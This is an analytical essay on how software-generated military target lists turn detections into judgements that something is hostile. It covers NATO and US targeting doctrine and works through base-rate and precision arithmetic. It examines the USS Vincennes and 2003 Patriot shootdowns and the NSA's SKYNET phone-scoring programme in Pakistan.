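# Machine-generated target lists and who decides that a target is hostile

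## How a detection becomes a decision that something is hostile

A machine-generated target list contains objects, places or people that software has picked out as possible targets for military attack. The software may search drone video, satellite images, radar returns, phone records or intelligence databases, and it usually ranks what it finds. Military staff then go through the entries and decide which to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, reports that armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. These systems inform or recommend and leave the formal decision to a person. Early ones followed handwritten decision trees. Recent ones learn patterns from large bodies of data, and reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine have drawn diplomats' attention.

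A person normally still approves each strike, but starts from a list that software has already filled, labelled and sorted. The approver is often not the only one who judged the target hostile, because the approval rests on earlier judgements, some of which engineers made years before. Who made that judgement also depends on what "hostile" means, since radar operators, soldiers and lawyers use the word for different things.

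### From sensor to attack

Take an invented case. A drone films a village road, and beside a barn stands a tracked vehicle with a gun.

In the sensing step, staff choose where to send the drone and which sensor to use, and this limits what the software can find. In the detection step, the software reports that something is present at a certain place in the image. It then classifies the object by attaching a label, here "tank". In older systems a programmer wrote the rule behind the label, whereas a machine-learning system derives it from labelled examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a missile in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), its comments on a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The system labels an object a missile to the degree that it matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The people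 who chose the categories and labelled the examples have therefore already done part of the judging. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) make the point more generally in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, writing that people may have to define target types during design and development, long before anyone uses the system.

The software also gives the vehicle a score, which may express confidence in the label or how much the vehicle matters. The operator cannot tell which from the number alone. A threshold then determines whether the vehicle goes on the list. Whoever sets the threshold, whether a commander, a staff officer or an engineer who left a default value in place, chooses how many wrong entries to accept in order to miss fewer real targets. Finally, the software sorts the entries into a candidate list, and a person might never look at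 those far down a long list. Blanchard and Bruun expect the order to influence which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on.

So far the software has only marked the vehicle as an object of interest, and nobody has judged whether anyone may attack it. An analyst now reviews the entry, perhaps comparing it with other images or intercepted calls, and either drops it or nominates it as a potential target.

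On paper, people carry out all the steps that follow. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), staff record what was detected, where it is, what function it serves and why it matters. They then enter it on a "candidate target list" of things that nobody has yet validated. This list comes later than the one the software produces, since analysts have already worked on each entry. Under US doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), an analyst's first nomination is only a request for further work on a potential target. Staff open an electronic folder on the target, which reaches the candidate list once it meets set standards and passes a quality check.

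During validation, officers judge whether attacking a target would be lawful. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander or a delegate does this, supported by operations staff, intelligence staff and a legal adviser. The board checks that the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement. It also checks the accuracy and credibility of the sources. If a source is a classifier, the board needs to know how often it is wrong, which is a different question from whether an informant is reliable.

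US commanders can add a further check by asking intelligence agencies to re-examine a target that is at high risk of being mischaracterised or that may also serve civilians. This check, called vetting, is optional. *JP 3-60* advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the workload, and the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's 230-page manual on target development, which warns of "negative strategic repercussions" when staff fail to take due care.

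Staff then nominate validated targets for attack, and the commander approves a prioritised list. NATO defines that list as a formal order to subordinate commands to engage the targets on it. The commander can delegate the authority to approve an engagement. Those who carry out the attack have their own duty to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military.

This slower process is for targets that planners know about in advance. For targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, staff go through the same steps more quickly, and under *JP 3-60* they may describe such a target in less detail before the attack. Holland Michel reports estimates that software could cut search and analysis times from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. The ICRC warns that a faster tempo can put civilians at greater risk if time pressure prevents staff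 from examining the available information thoroughly. Staff can also use software in the later steps, including validation and even the assessment of whether a target is lawful, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024).

### Preselecting, recommending and attacking

The idea that software should pick out objects for a human operator to identify dates from well before the current systems. *Remote image management system (RIMS)*, a US patent (Lahn, 2005), describes a way to find things on the ground with a drone weighing under 4.5 kilograms, which could carry only a weak infrared camera with a narrow view. Lahn calculates that at 60 kilometres an hour and a height of 100 metres, an object stays in view for at most three seconds, while an operator needs five to nine seconds to recognise it. A software "clutter filter" therefore removes what it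 classifies as non-targets and highlights the remaining "objects of interest" for the operator to identify. Lahn expected this filter and a movable mirror for the camera to cut the time needed to search about ten square kilometres from five hours to half an hour.

In Lahn's account, the unaided operator had to tell targets from non-targets and friend from foe. The filter takes over much of the first job. Nothing in the design does the second, so it stays with the operator. This division is not entirely clear, because Lahn also lists "target identification" among the algorithms that the filter may run. Discarding an object is also a judgement, because a real target that the filter discards never reaches the operator unless the operator switches the filter off. Lahn allows this, but it gives up the time the filter saved. Lahn also foresaw that the operator might fall behind the preselected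 objects in a crowded area, and added a control to slow the playback. The patent contains no figure for how often the filter is wrong.

A system like Lahn's differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Whether a person must act before an attack can depend on a system's setting. In the manual mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself.

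Some decision-support outputs leave more to the user than others. Software that translates intercepted calls or finds vehicles in a picture leaves a person to conclude that something is a target, while software that ranks people or buildings for attack presents that conclusion. Wood and colleagues argue that such recommendations let people offload the morally weighty choice of whom to kill, even where the formal decision remains entirely human. They concede that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, but the two differ in how much depends on the output. The ICRC similarly worries that software merging several steps into one result can reduce the person's role to "either approving or negating" a plan. For this reason Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against taking the word "support" at face value. Psychologists who study automation bias test whether people given such recommendations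 examine them or defer to them.

### Three meanings of "hostile"

On a radar screen, "hostile" is an identity label. A tracking system follows each moving object as a "track", and an operator or the software gives the track one of a standard set of identities: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. The label expresses a belief about whose side the object is on, and the evidence for that belief may have little to do with what the object looks like. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report on how forces tell friend from foe, gives the example of a fighter identified by the enemy airfield it took off from, because long-range surveillance has followed it since takeoff.

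An identity label does not give permission to shoot. Under *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US standard for air-defence displays, separate marks on a track show that a hold-fire or cease-fire order applies to it. The label can still obscure other information. For example, purple has been an optional fill colour for civilian tracks in US map symbols, but a civilian track labelled "suspect" or "hostile" stays red.

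For soldiers the word belongs to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fight. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for American military lawyers, explains three terms from the US standing rules of 2005, which were still in force when it appeared:

- A *declared hostile force* is any civilian, paramilitary or military force, or any terrorists, that the competent US authority has declared hostile. US units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.
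- A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others whom they protect, or force that directly impedes the forces' mission.
- *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force of that kind. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and personnel at any level may make the determination from the facts they know at the time.

Once a force has been declared hostile, the basis for attack "shifts from conduct to status", in the handbook's words. A target list then only has to establish that a person belongs to that force, which people try to infer from databases. To find hostile intent, someone has to judge what a person is about to do. Allies disagree about how far that judgement may go. Gaston (2017) describes European forces in Afghanistan working with a much narrower idea of self-defence, and a British soldier who thought a narrow rule would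 get more comrades killed.

The law of war defines what may be attacked without using the word "hostile." It permits attacks on military objectives, which include objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. It also permits attacks on combatants, and on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Geneva Conventions do not define direct participation, and NATO acknowledges that its member states interpret it differently. When there is doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, NATO's doctrine presumes that it is not. The doctrine also warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack.

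The three meanings of "hostile" often apply together and are easy to confuse, but an operator who confirms one has not confirmed the others. A wounded soldier who belongs to a declared hostile force is still protected. A farmer who fires on a patrol commits a hostile act without belonging to any force, and may be an ordinary civilian again the next morning. An airliner that is off course can be labelled hostile on a screen while remaining a civilian object. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace a human judgement that a person or object may lawfully be attacked.

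### What the picture leaves out

Suppose the vehicle beside the barn is correctly labeled as a T-72 tank. Russia and Ukraine have both fought with T-72s, and each has captured tanks from the other. A detector trained on the T-72's shape cannot use that shape to determine which side owns the tank. Identifying the owner requires other information, such as painted markings, a radio signal, the direction the tank came from, or a report of where one's own units are.

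The ICRC compares two possible outputs. One classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other predicts with 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The second output adds whose vehicle it is, whether it is dangerous and how to respond, and the single percentage seems to cover all of this. A user cannot tell whether the uncertainty is about the type of vehicle or the army it belongs to, and the difference matters for the decision to fire.

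The gap between detecting something and deciding that it is hostile is wider with people, because their status often depends on what they have done or what function they perform. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a policeman. An officer who directs attacks from a desk looks like a clerk. A camera that finds a civilian at home cannot show that he carried ammunition to a firing position earlier. Buildings pose the same problem. A warehouse can become a military objective because of what somebody stores in it, even though it looks the same from above.

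Software can work around this only by using substitutes for the missing fact. Blanchard and Bruun describe lists that mark a person as a potential target because data on the person's daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. Such an entry can be wrong because the earlier suspicion was wrong or because innocent people can have similar habits.

### How many entries are wrong

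A *false positive* is an entry on the list that is not a lawful target, and a *false negative* is a real target that the list leaves out. The software catches a share *s* of real targets. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of everything else that it wrongly lists. An officer holding the list also needs to know its *precision*, the share of entries that are correct. Precision depends on *s*, *f* and the *base rate*, *p*, which is the share of real targets among everything the software examined.

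The formula follows from counting. Of all the objects examined, a share *p* × *s* are real targets that reach the list, and a share (1 − *p*) × *f* are wrong entries. Hence

precision = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile in the legal sense, meaning they are lawful targets. It lists 90% of the hostile objects and wrongly lists 5% of the rest. The list then has 90 correct entries and 495 wrong ones (5% of 9,900), so its precision, the share of entries that are correct, is about 15%. If 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were hostile, the same software, with the same error rates, would list 4,500 objects correctly and 250 wrongly, and its precision would be about 95%.

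| | 100 hostile in 10,000 | 5,000 hostile in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 90 | 4,500 |
| Wrong entries | 495 | 250 |
| Real targets missed | 10 | 500 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 95% |
| Objects sorted correctly overall | about 95% | about 93% |

The last row shows why a system's overall accuracy is misleading on its own. In the first case the software sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but 9,405 of those are harmless objects that it rightly ignores. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though more than five in six entries on the list are wrong. Accuracy is slightly lower in the second case, although a far larger share of the entries on the list is correct.

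A test on a range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform over a city. An officer who moves the search from a front line to a town lowers the base rate, and therefore the precision, even if the software's settings stay the same. To reach 90% precision in the first case while still catching 90% of the targets, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%, or about ten mistakes among the 9,900 objects that are not targets. Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more real targets. If a stricter setting caught only 60 of the 100 targets and cut the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the list would have 60 correct entries and about 50 wrong ones, and 40 real targets would be missing.

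Human review acts as a second filter. If an analyst reviews the first list of 585 entries, keeping 95% of the correct ones and removing 80% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct entries and 99 wrong ones remain. Even after this careful review, more than half of the remaining entries are wrong. The calculation also overstates how well the analyst would do, because it assumes that the entries the software got wrong are no harder for a person to judge than any others. If the analyst and the software look at the same blurred picture, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

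## Air defence before machine learning: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

American air-defence crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, because they mistook each aircraft for an attacker. Their systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, followed rules written by people and used no machine learning. Writers on military AI still cite both cases, usually for opposite lessons. They say the ship's crew trusted their own interpretation over correct data, while the Patriot crews trusted a wrong label. The official inquiries support only part of this account.

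### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers that kept a file on each object it tracked, consoles that displayed these files, and missile controls. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing 290 people.

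Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings, with comments by his superiors, make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Navy analysts recovered the ship's data tapes, so Fogarty could compare what Aegis had recorded with what sailors remembered. Much of the comparison concerns the aircraft's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

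| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 nautical miles, Mode III code 6760 | An operator enters it as "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles away | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14; another sailor tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
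| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | The captain holds fire; some sailors later recall that the altitude was falling |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, climbing | The captain's air-defence adviser hears reports of falling altitude |
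| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 at impact | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet and descending |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late and flew three or four miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide corridor. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre alone in one July week. Sailors who judged by past challenges would have badly underestimated how common airliners were.

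The Mode II reading probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor had queried the track as it left the airport using a separate device, the remote control indicator, which accepted replies only from a set range. He had to move that range by hand as the aircraft moved, but he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered, and its code would have appeared to be the airliner's. Fogarty could not identify the aircraft that replied, but the main Aegis file, which tied each reply to a track, never held a Mode II code for Flight 655. Another sailor queried the airliner again after the Mode II report and got only Mode III.

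The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the consoles showed it climbing throughout. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had become convinced that the track was an F-14, called out updates over the internal voice circuit whenever he found a gap. Fogarty thought he might have called out the range, which was falling, and others took the numbers for altitudes, or he might have misread his console. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already expects. Memory added to the error. Several sailors remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which is on the tapes, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling.

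The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and a jammed gun, and his large screen could not show altitude in real time.

The crew's version became the first official account. That afternoon the ship reported a descending aircraft with a Mode II code. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the plane had been diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's report contradicted him on all three points.

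### What Aegis had and had not identified

The two recent accounts of the Vincennes case disagree about whether Aegis identified the airliner correctly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that it did and that the crew rejected its output, which they present as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The claim goes back to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report that Kahn co-wrote for CSET at Georgetown University, and that report cites a 2018 article in a naval magazine. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and that the crew trusted the icon over hard data, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner. Brookings' *In the Loop* contains an earlier version of the same story.

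The inquiry's evidence does not fit either account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". Aegis had a correct Mode III code for Flight 655, but the code could not establish that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along airline routes. Its speed did not settle the question either, since it was flying at about 380 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Kahn and her colleagues are right that the crew's reports departed from correct data, above all on altitude. But Aegis gave the crew no identification to reject, and there is no sign that they distrusted the system, although the adviser did not look at it.

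The label that Crootof describes did appear on the screen, but it was an operator who entered "assumed enemy" and a sailor who typed the F-14 tag. The crew could not have checked the label against the aircraft's size, because the ship's radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. If anyone relied too much on equipment, it was the identification supervisor, who took a reading from the remote control indicator without moving its range setting. After that, each person relied on what a colleague said.

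The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". But Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

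Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it shifts attention to the first label. An operator had entered it within a minute of takeoff, under an instruction that the Pentagon deleted from the published report. From then on the airliner's crew had to prove it was harmless, mainly by answering the radio or turning away. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

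Aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, even though it might have been an F-14. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, its lack of radar emissions and how such aircraft had behaved before. His position was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gunfight. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner on a pilgrimage route and telling an officer, but the officer did not remember this.

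Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check what he told the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the adviser as Commander Lustig. Crowe advised against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

### Two aircraft taken for missiles

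In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army deployed Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot missile struck a Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

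The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traced the mistake to a classification rule. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat to the coalition from Iraqi weapons. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.

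A reply from the transponder would have prevented this. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links, not that the weapon fired by itself.

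The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given little attention to spotting false alarms. They launched, and the inquiry later judged that the symbol would probably have changed with the Tornado's flight path if they had waited.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, but CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. The key step was classifying the object as a missile or an aircraft, and the software had done that before the crew gave its approval.

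The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved more people. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala. Two Patriot batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered a launch, which killed White. The military took more than 20 months to release the investigation report, according to Ricks (2004), *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the summary Central Command published did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet, so it is unclear whether they made separate mistakes or shared one source of error. In either case, receiving reports from two batteries did not protect the command centre from error.

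The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both Patriot cases and reported that one aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The panel found three main weaknesses. The encrypted transponder system worked very poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

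In 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If those nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft were all the batteries fired at, about 82% of their targets were enemy missiles. The two mistakes amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate would look excellent in a test, but the panel reckoned that with more than 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur. The low base rate of enemy missiles had the same effect here as a low base rate of real targets has on a list of possible ground targets.

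The two governments stressed different causes for the loss of the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that several factors contributed, including Patriot's wide criteria and its rules of engagement. Repairing the transponder would fix the cause that the American officials identified, but the British finding implies that the criteria also need to be rewritten.

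### What a person in charge could have checked

The Defense Science Board wanted more "operator involvement and control" of Patriot. CSET contrasts the Army, which trained crews to rely on Patriot, with the Navy, which assigned several sailors to identify each track and preferred their decisions to the machine's. The Vincennes had the human involvement that the board wanted for Patriot and still shot down an airliner, so on its own that case makes the board's remedy look weak.

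The Vincennes crew could check more than the Patriot crew. On the Vincennes, the adviser had the correct altitude in front of him, and Captain Rogers had at least three and a half minutes from first learning of the aircraft. He let it come ten miles closer than he had planned, but nobody used the time to compare the reports with the console. The Patriot crew had about a minute and, without their normal links, little beyond the symbol to judge by. More authority to refuse would have helped them only if they had doubted the symbol or had another source to consult. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

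In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew, a researcher at Australia's defence science agency, considers what a commander can be responsible for. He argues that a command system can undermine a commander's moral agency if it prevents him from finding out whether its information is true. This describes the Patriot crew better than the Vincennes. Captain Rogers could have asked someone to read out the altitude again, although his screen and the gunfight made that unlikely.

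Full automation would not necessarily have saved Flight 655 either. Fogarty's remark that the captain might have held fire on Aegis data alone was about a person reading the data. A program set to attack any aircraft that was labelled an assumed enemy, approaching the ship and not answering warnings could still have fired, even with accurate altitude data. The outcome would have depended on who wrote that rule and what evidence it accepted that an aircraft was not hostile.

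Both crews had worked under such a presumption. On the Vincennes, an unidentified aircraft leaving Iran was classed as an assumed enemy, and Patriot's software treated a missing transponder reply as one sign of a missile. Silence was weak evidence in both cases, because a busy pilot or a broken transponder can cause it as easily as an attacker can. The Navy kept the presumption after 1988. CSET quotes a 1991 training manual which warned that the transponder equipment might be faulty. The manual still told sailors that if they got no correct reply and had little time, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

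*Machine Failing (2024)* looks for the cause even earlier, in how the armed forces developed the software, sometimes decades before the accident. The inquiries partly support this. Fogarty noted that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and the Patriot panel found that the system was built for heavier missile attacks than Iraq could mount. A crew cannot correct such a mismatch in a minute, but commanders who move a system to a new theatre have more time and could test its criteria against local air traffic before anyone has to rely on them.

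Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the captain's screen and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft over the Gulf harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Airliners could then have shown they were harmless without using a radio, but every lower flight would have remained under suspicion, including any that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas. Crist rejected the message because the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter.

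## Scoring a whole population: the NSA's SKYNET programme in Pakistan

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries each had to judge one aircraft that seemed to be coming at them. In Pakistan, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, scored the phones of almost everyone who had a mobile, about 55 million in all. Its SKYNET programme was looking for the few phones carried by couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015), a news site, revealed the programme by publishing two sets of classified slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The main set, from June 2012, presents preliminary results. The NSA declined to answer detailed questions about SKYNET, so there is no official public account of how it used the method.

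### Phones that move like a courier's

The CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers, partly through calling patterns. SKYNET looked for more couriers in phone metadata, which records which phones contacted each other, when and from where. The NSA was obtaining this metadata in bulk from major Pakistani telephone companies, according to the second set of slides, *SKYNET* (The Intercept, 2015).

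Analysts decided what counted as suspicious. They had a rough courier route, which the targets themselves had described, so they asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom those travellers called on arrival. They also looked for phone users who only received calls, often changed SIM cards or handsets, repeatedly switched their phones off, or took overnight trips. A trader who drives from Peshawar to Lahore every other week and swaps SIM cards to get cheaper calls would match several of these criteria.

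Some of SKYNET was ordinary database searching. The machine-learning part modelled how couriers behave, using 80 features of each phone's travel and calls. It did not trace calls outward from known suspects, so a phone could score highly even if its user had never contacted anyone the NSA was watching.

### Seven known phones

The analysts had seven examples of couriers to learn from, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. One courier may have used several phones, so the examples may represent fewer than seven people. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) nevertheless describes them as seven known terrorists.

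The NSA's first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would have been 11 million across Pakistan.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random part of the data and classifies a phone through a series of questions about its features, such as whether it has appeared in more than a certain number of places. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The analysts trained the forest on six of the seven courier phones and a random sample of ordinary ones, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this so that each courier phone was left out once. The NSA slides give a false-positive rate of 0.18% "if we're allowed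 to miss half" of the couriers.

To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data lowered the false-positive rate to 0.008%.

| Method | False-positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones already under surveillance among the 500 top scores | Among the 100 top scores |
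|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The error rates come from a test on about 100,000 phones, and the last two columns from a run on all 55 million. The random forest was clearly far better than the first method, but seven courier phones are too few to show how good it was. It missed half of them, so it found three or four. If it found four, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 18% to 90%. To measure a catch rate of about half to within ten percentage points, the NSA would have needed roughly 100 known couriers who resembled the ones it had not yet found.

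The lower false-positive rate is also based on only eight phones (0.008% of 100,000). Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.0035% to 0.016%, or roughly 1,900 to 8,700 of the 55 million phones.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised a more basic objection when the technology site Ars Technica showed him the slides. He said that if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". The analysts avoided this problem with the courier phones by leaving each one out of the training data before testing the model on it. It is unclear whether they did the same with the ordinary phones. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so if the analysts used the same 100,000 phones for both training and testing, the real false-positive rate would be higher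 than the slides show.

The extra training phones are a further reason for caution, because nobody had established that their users were couriers. The analysts had selected them for unusual travel, which the model also scores. When they added these phones, one measure, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each known courier's position on the list, so a higher figure is better. Both figures are below 1/7, so none of the seven known couriers' phones came top of its list.

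MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the second set of slides lists as a partner in SKYNET, later published research on the general problem of evaluating such software. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) describes two difficulties, both of which applied in Pakistan: one class is much rarer than the other, and correct labels are scarce and expensive.

### How 0.008% becomes a list of mostly wrong phones

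If the error rates on the slides are right, the programme would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones at a false-positive rate of 0.18%, and about 4,400 at 0.008%. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) treats the larger figure as a number of Pakistanis, but the slides refer to phones, and many people have more than one.

The precision of the list also depends on the number of couriers, which the slides do not give. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the software would find 500 and miss the other 500. Precision would then be 500 in 99,500 flagged phones, or about 0.5%, at the higher false-positive rate, and 500 in 4,900, or about 10%, at the lower one. With only 100 courier phones, it would be about 0.05% and 1%. Even in the best of these four cases, about nine in ten flagged phones would not belong to couriers.

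At this rate, the software wrongly flags one in every 12,500 ordinary phones, and there are so many ordinary phones that the mistakes far outnumber the couriers. If there were 1,000 courier phones to find and the list had to be 90% correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one phone in a million, a rate 80 times lower than the best on the slides.

Hosni and Vulpiani point out that a spam filter with a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good. But when a search for a few dangerous people covers a large population, even a low error rate produces many false positives. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports that the European Union's screening of air passengers would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9% accurate.

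The NSA's test slightly understates the software's accuracy because the analysts assumed that every phone in the random sample belonged to an innocent person. If the software found a courier they did not know about, they counted it as a mistake. With 1,000 courier phones in the country, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two, and the software would find one of them. One wrongly counted phone hardly matters among 180 false positives. It matters more among eight, but correcting for it raises the precision only from about 10% to 11%.

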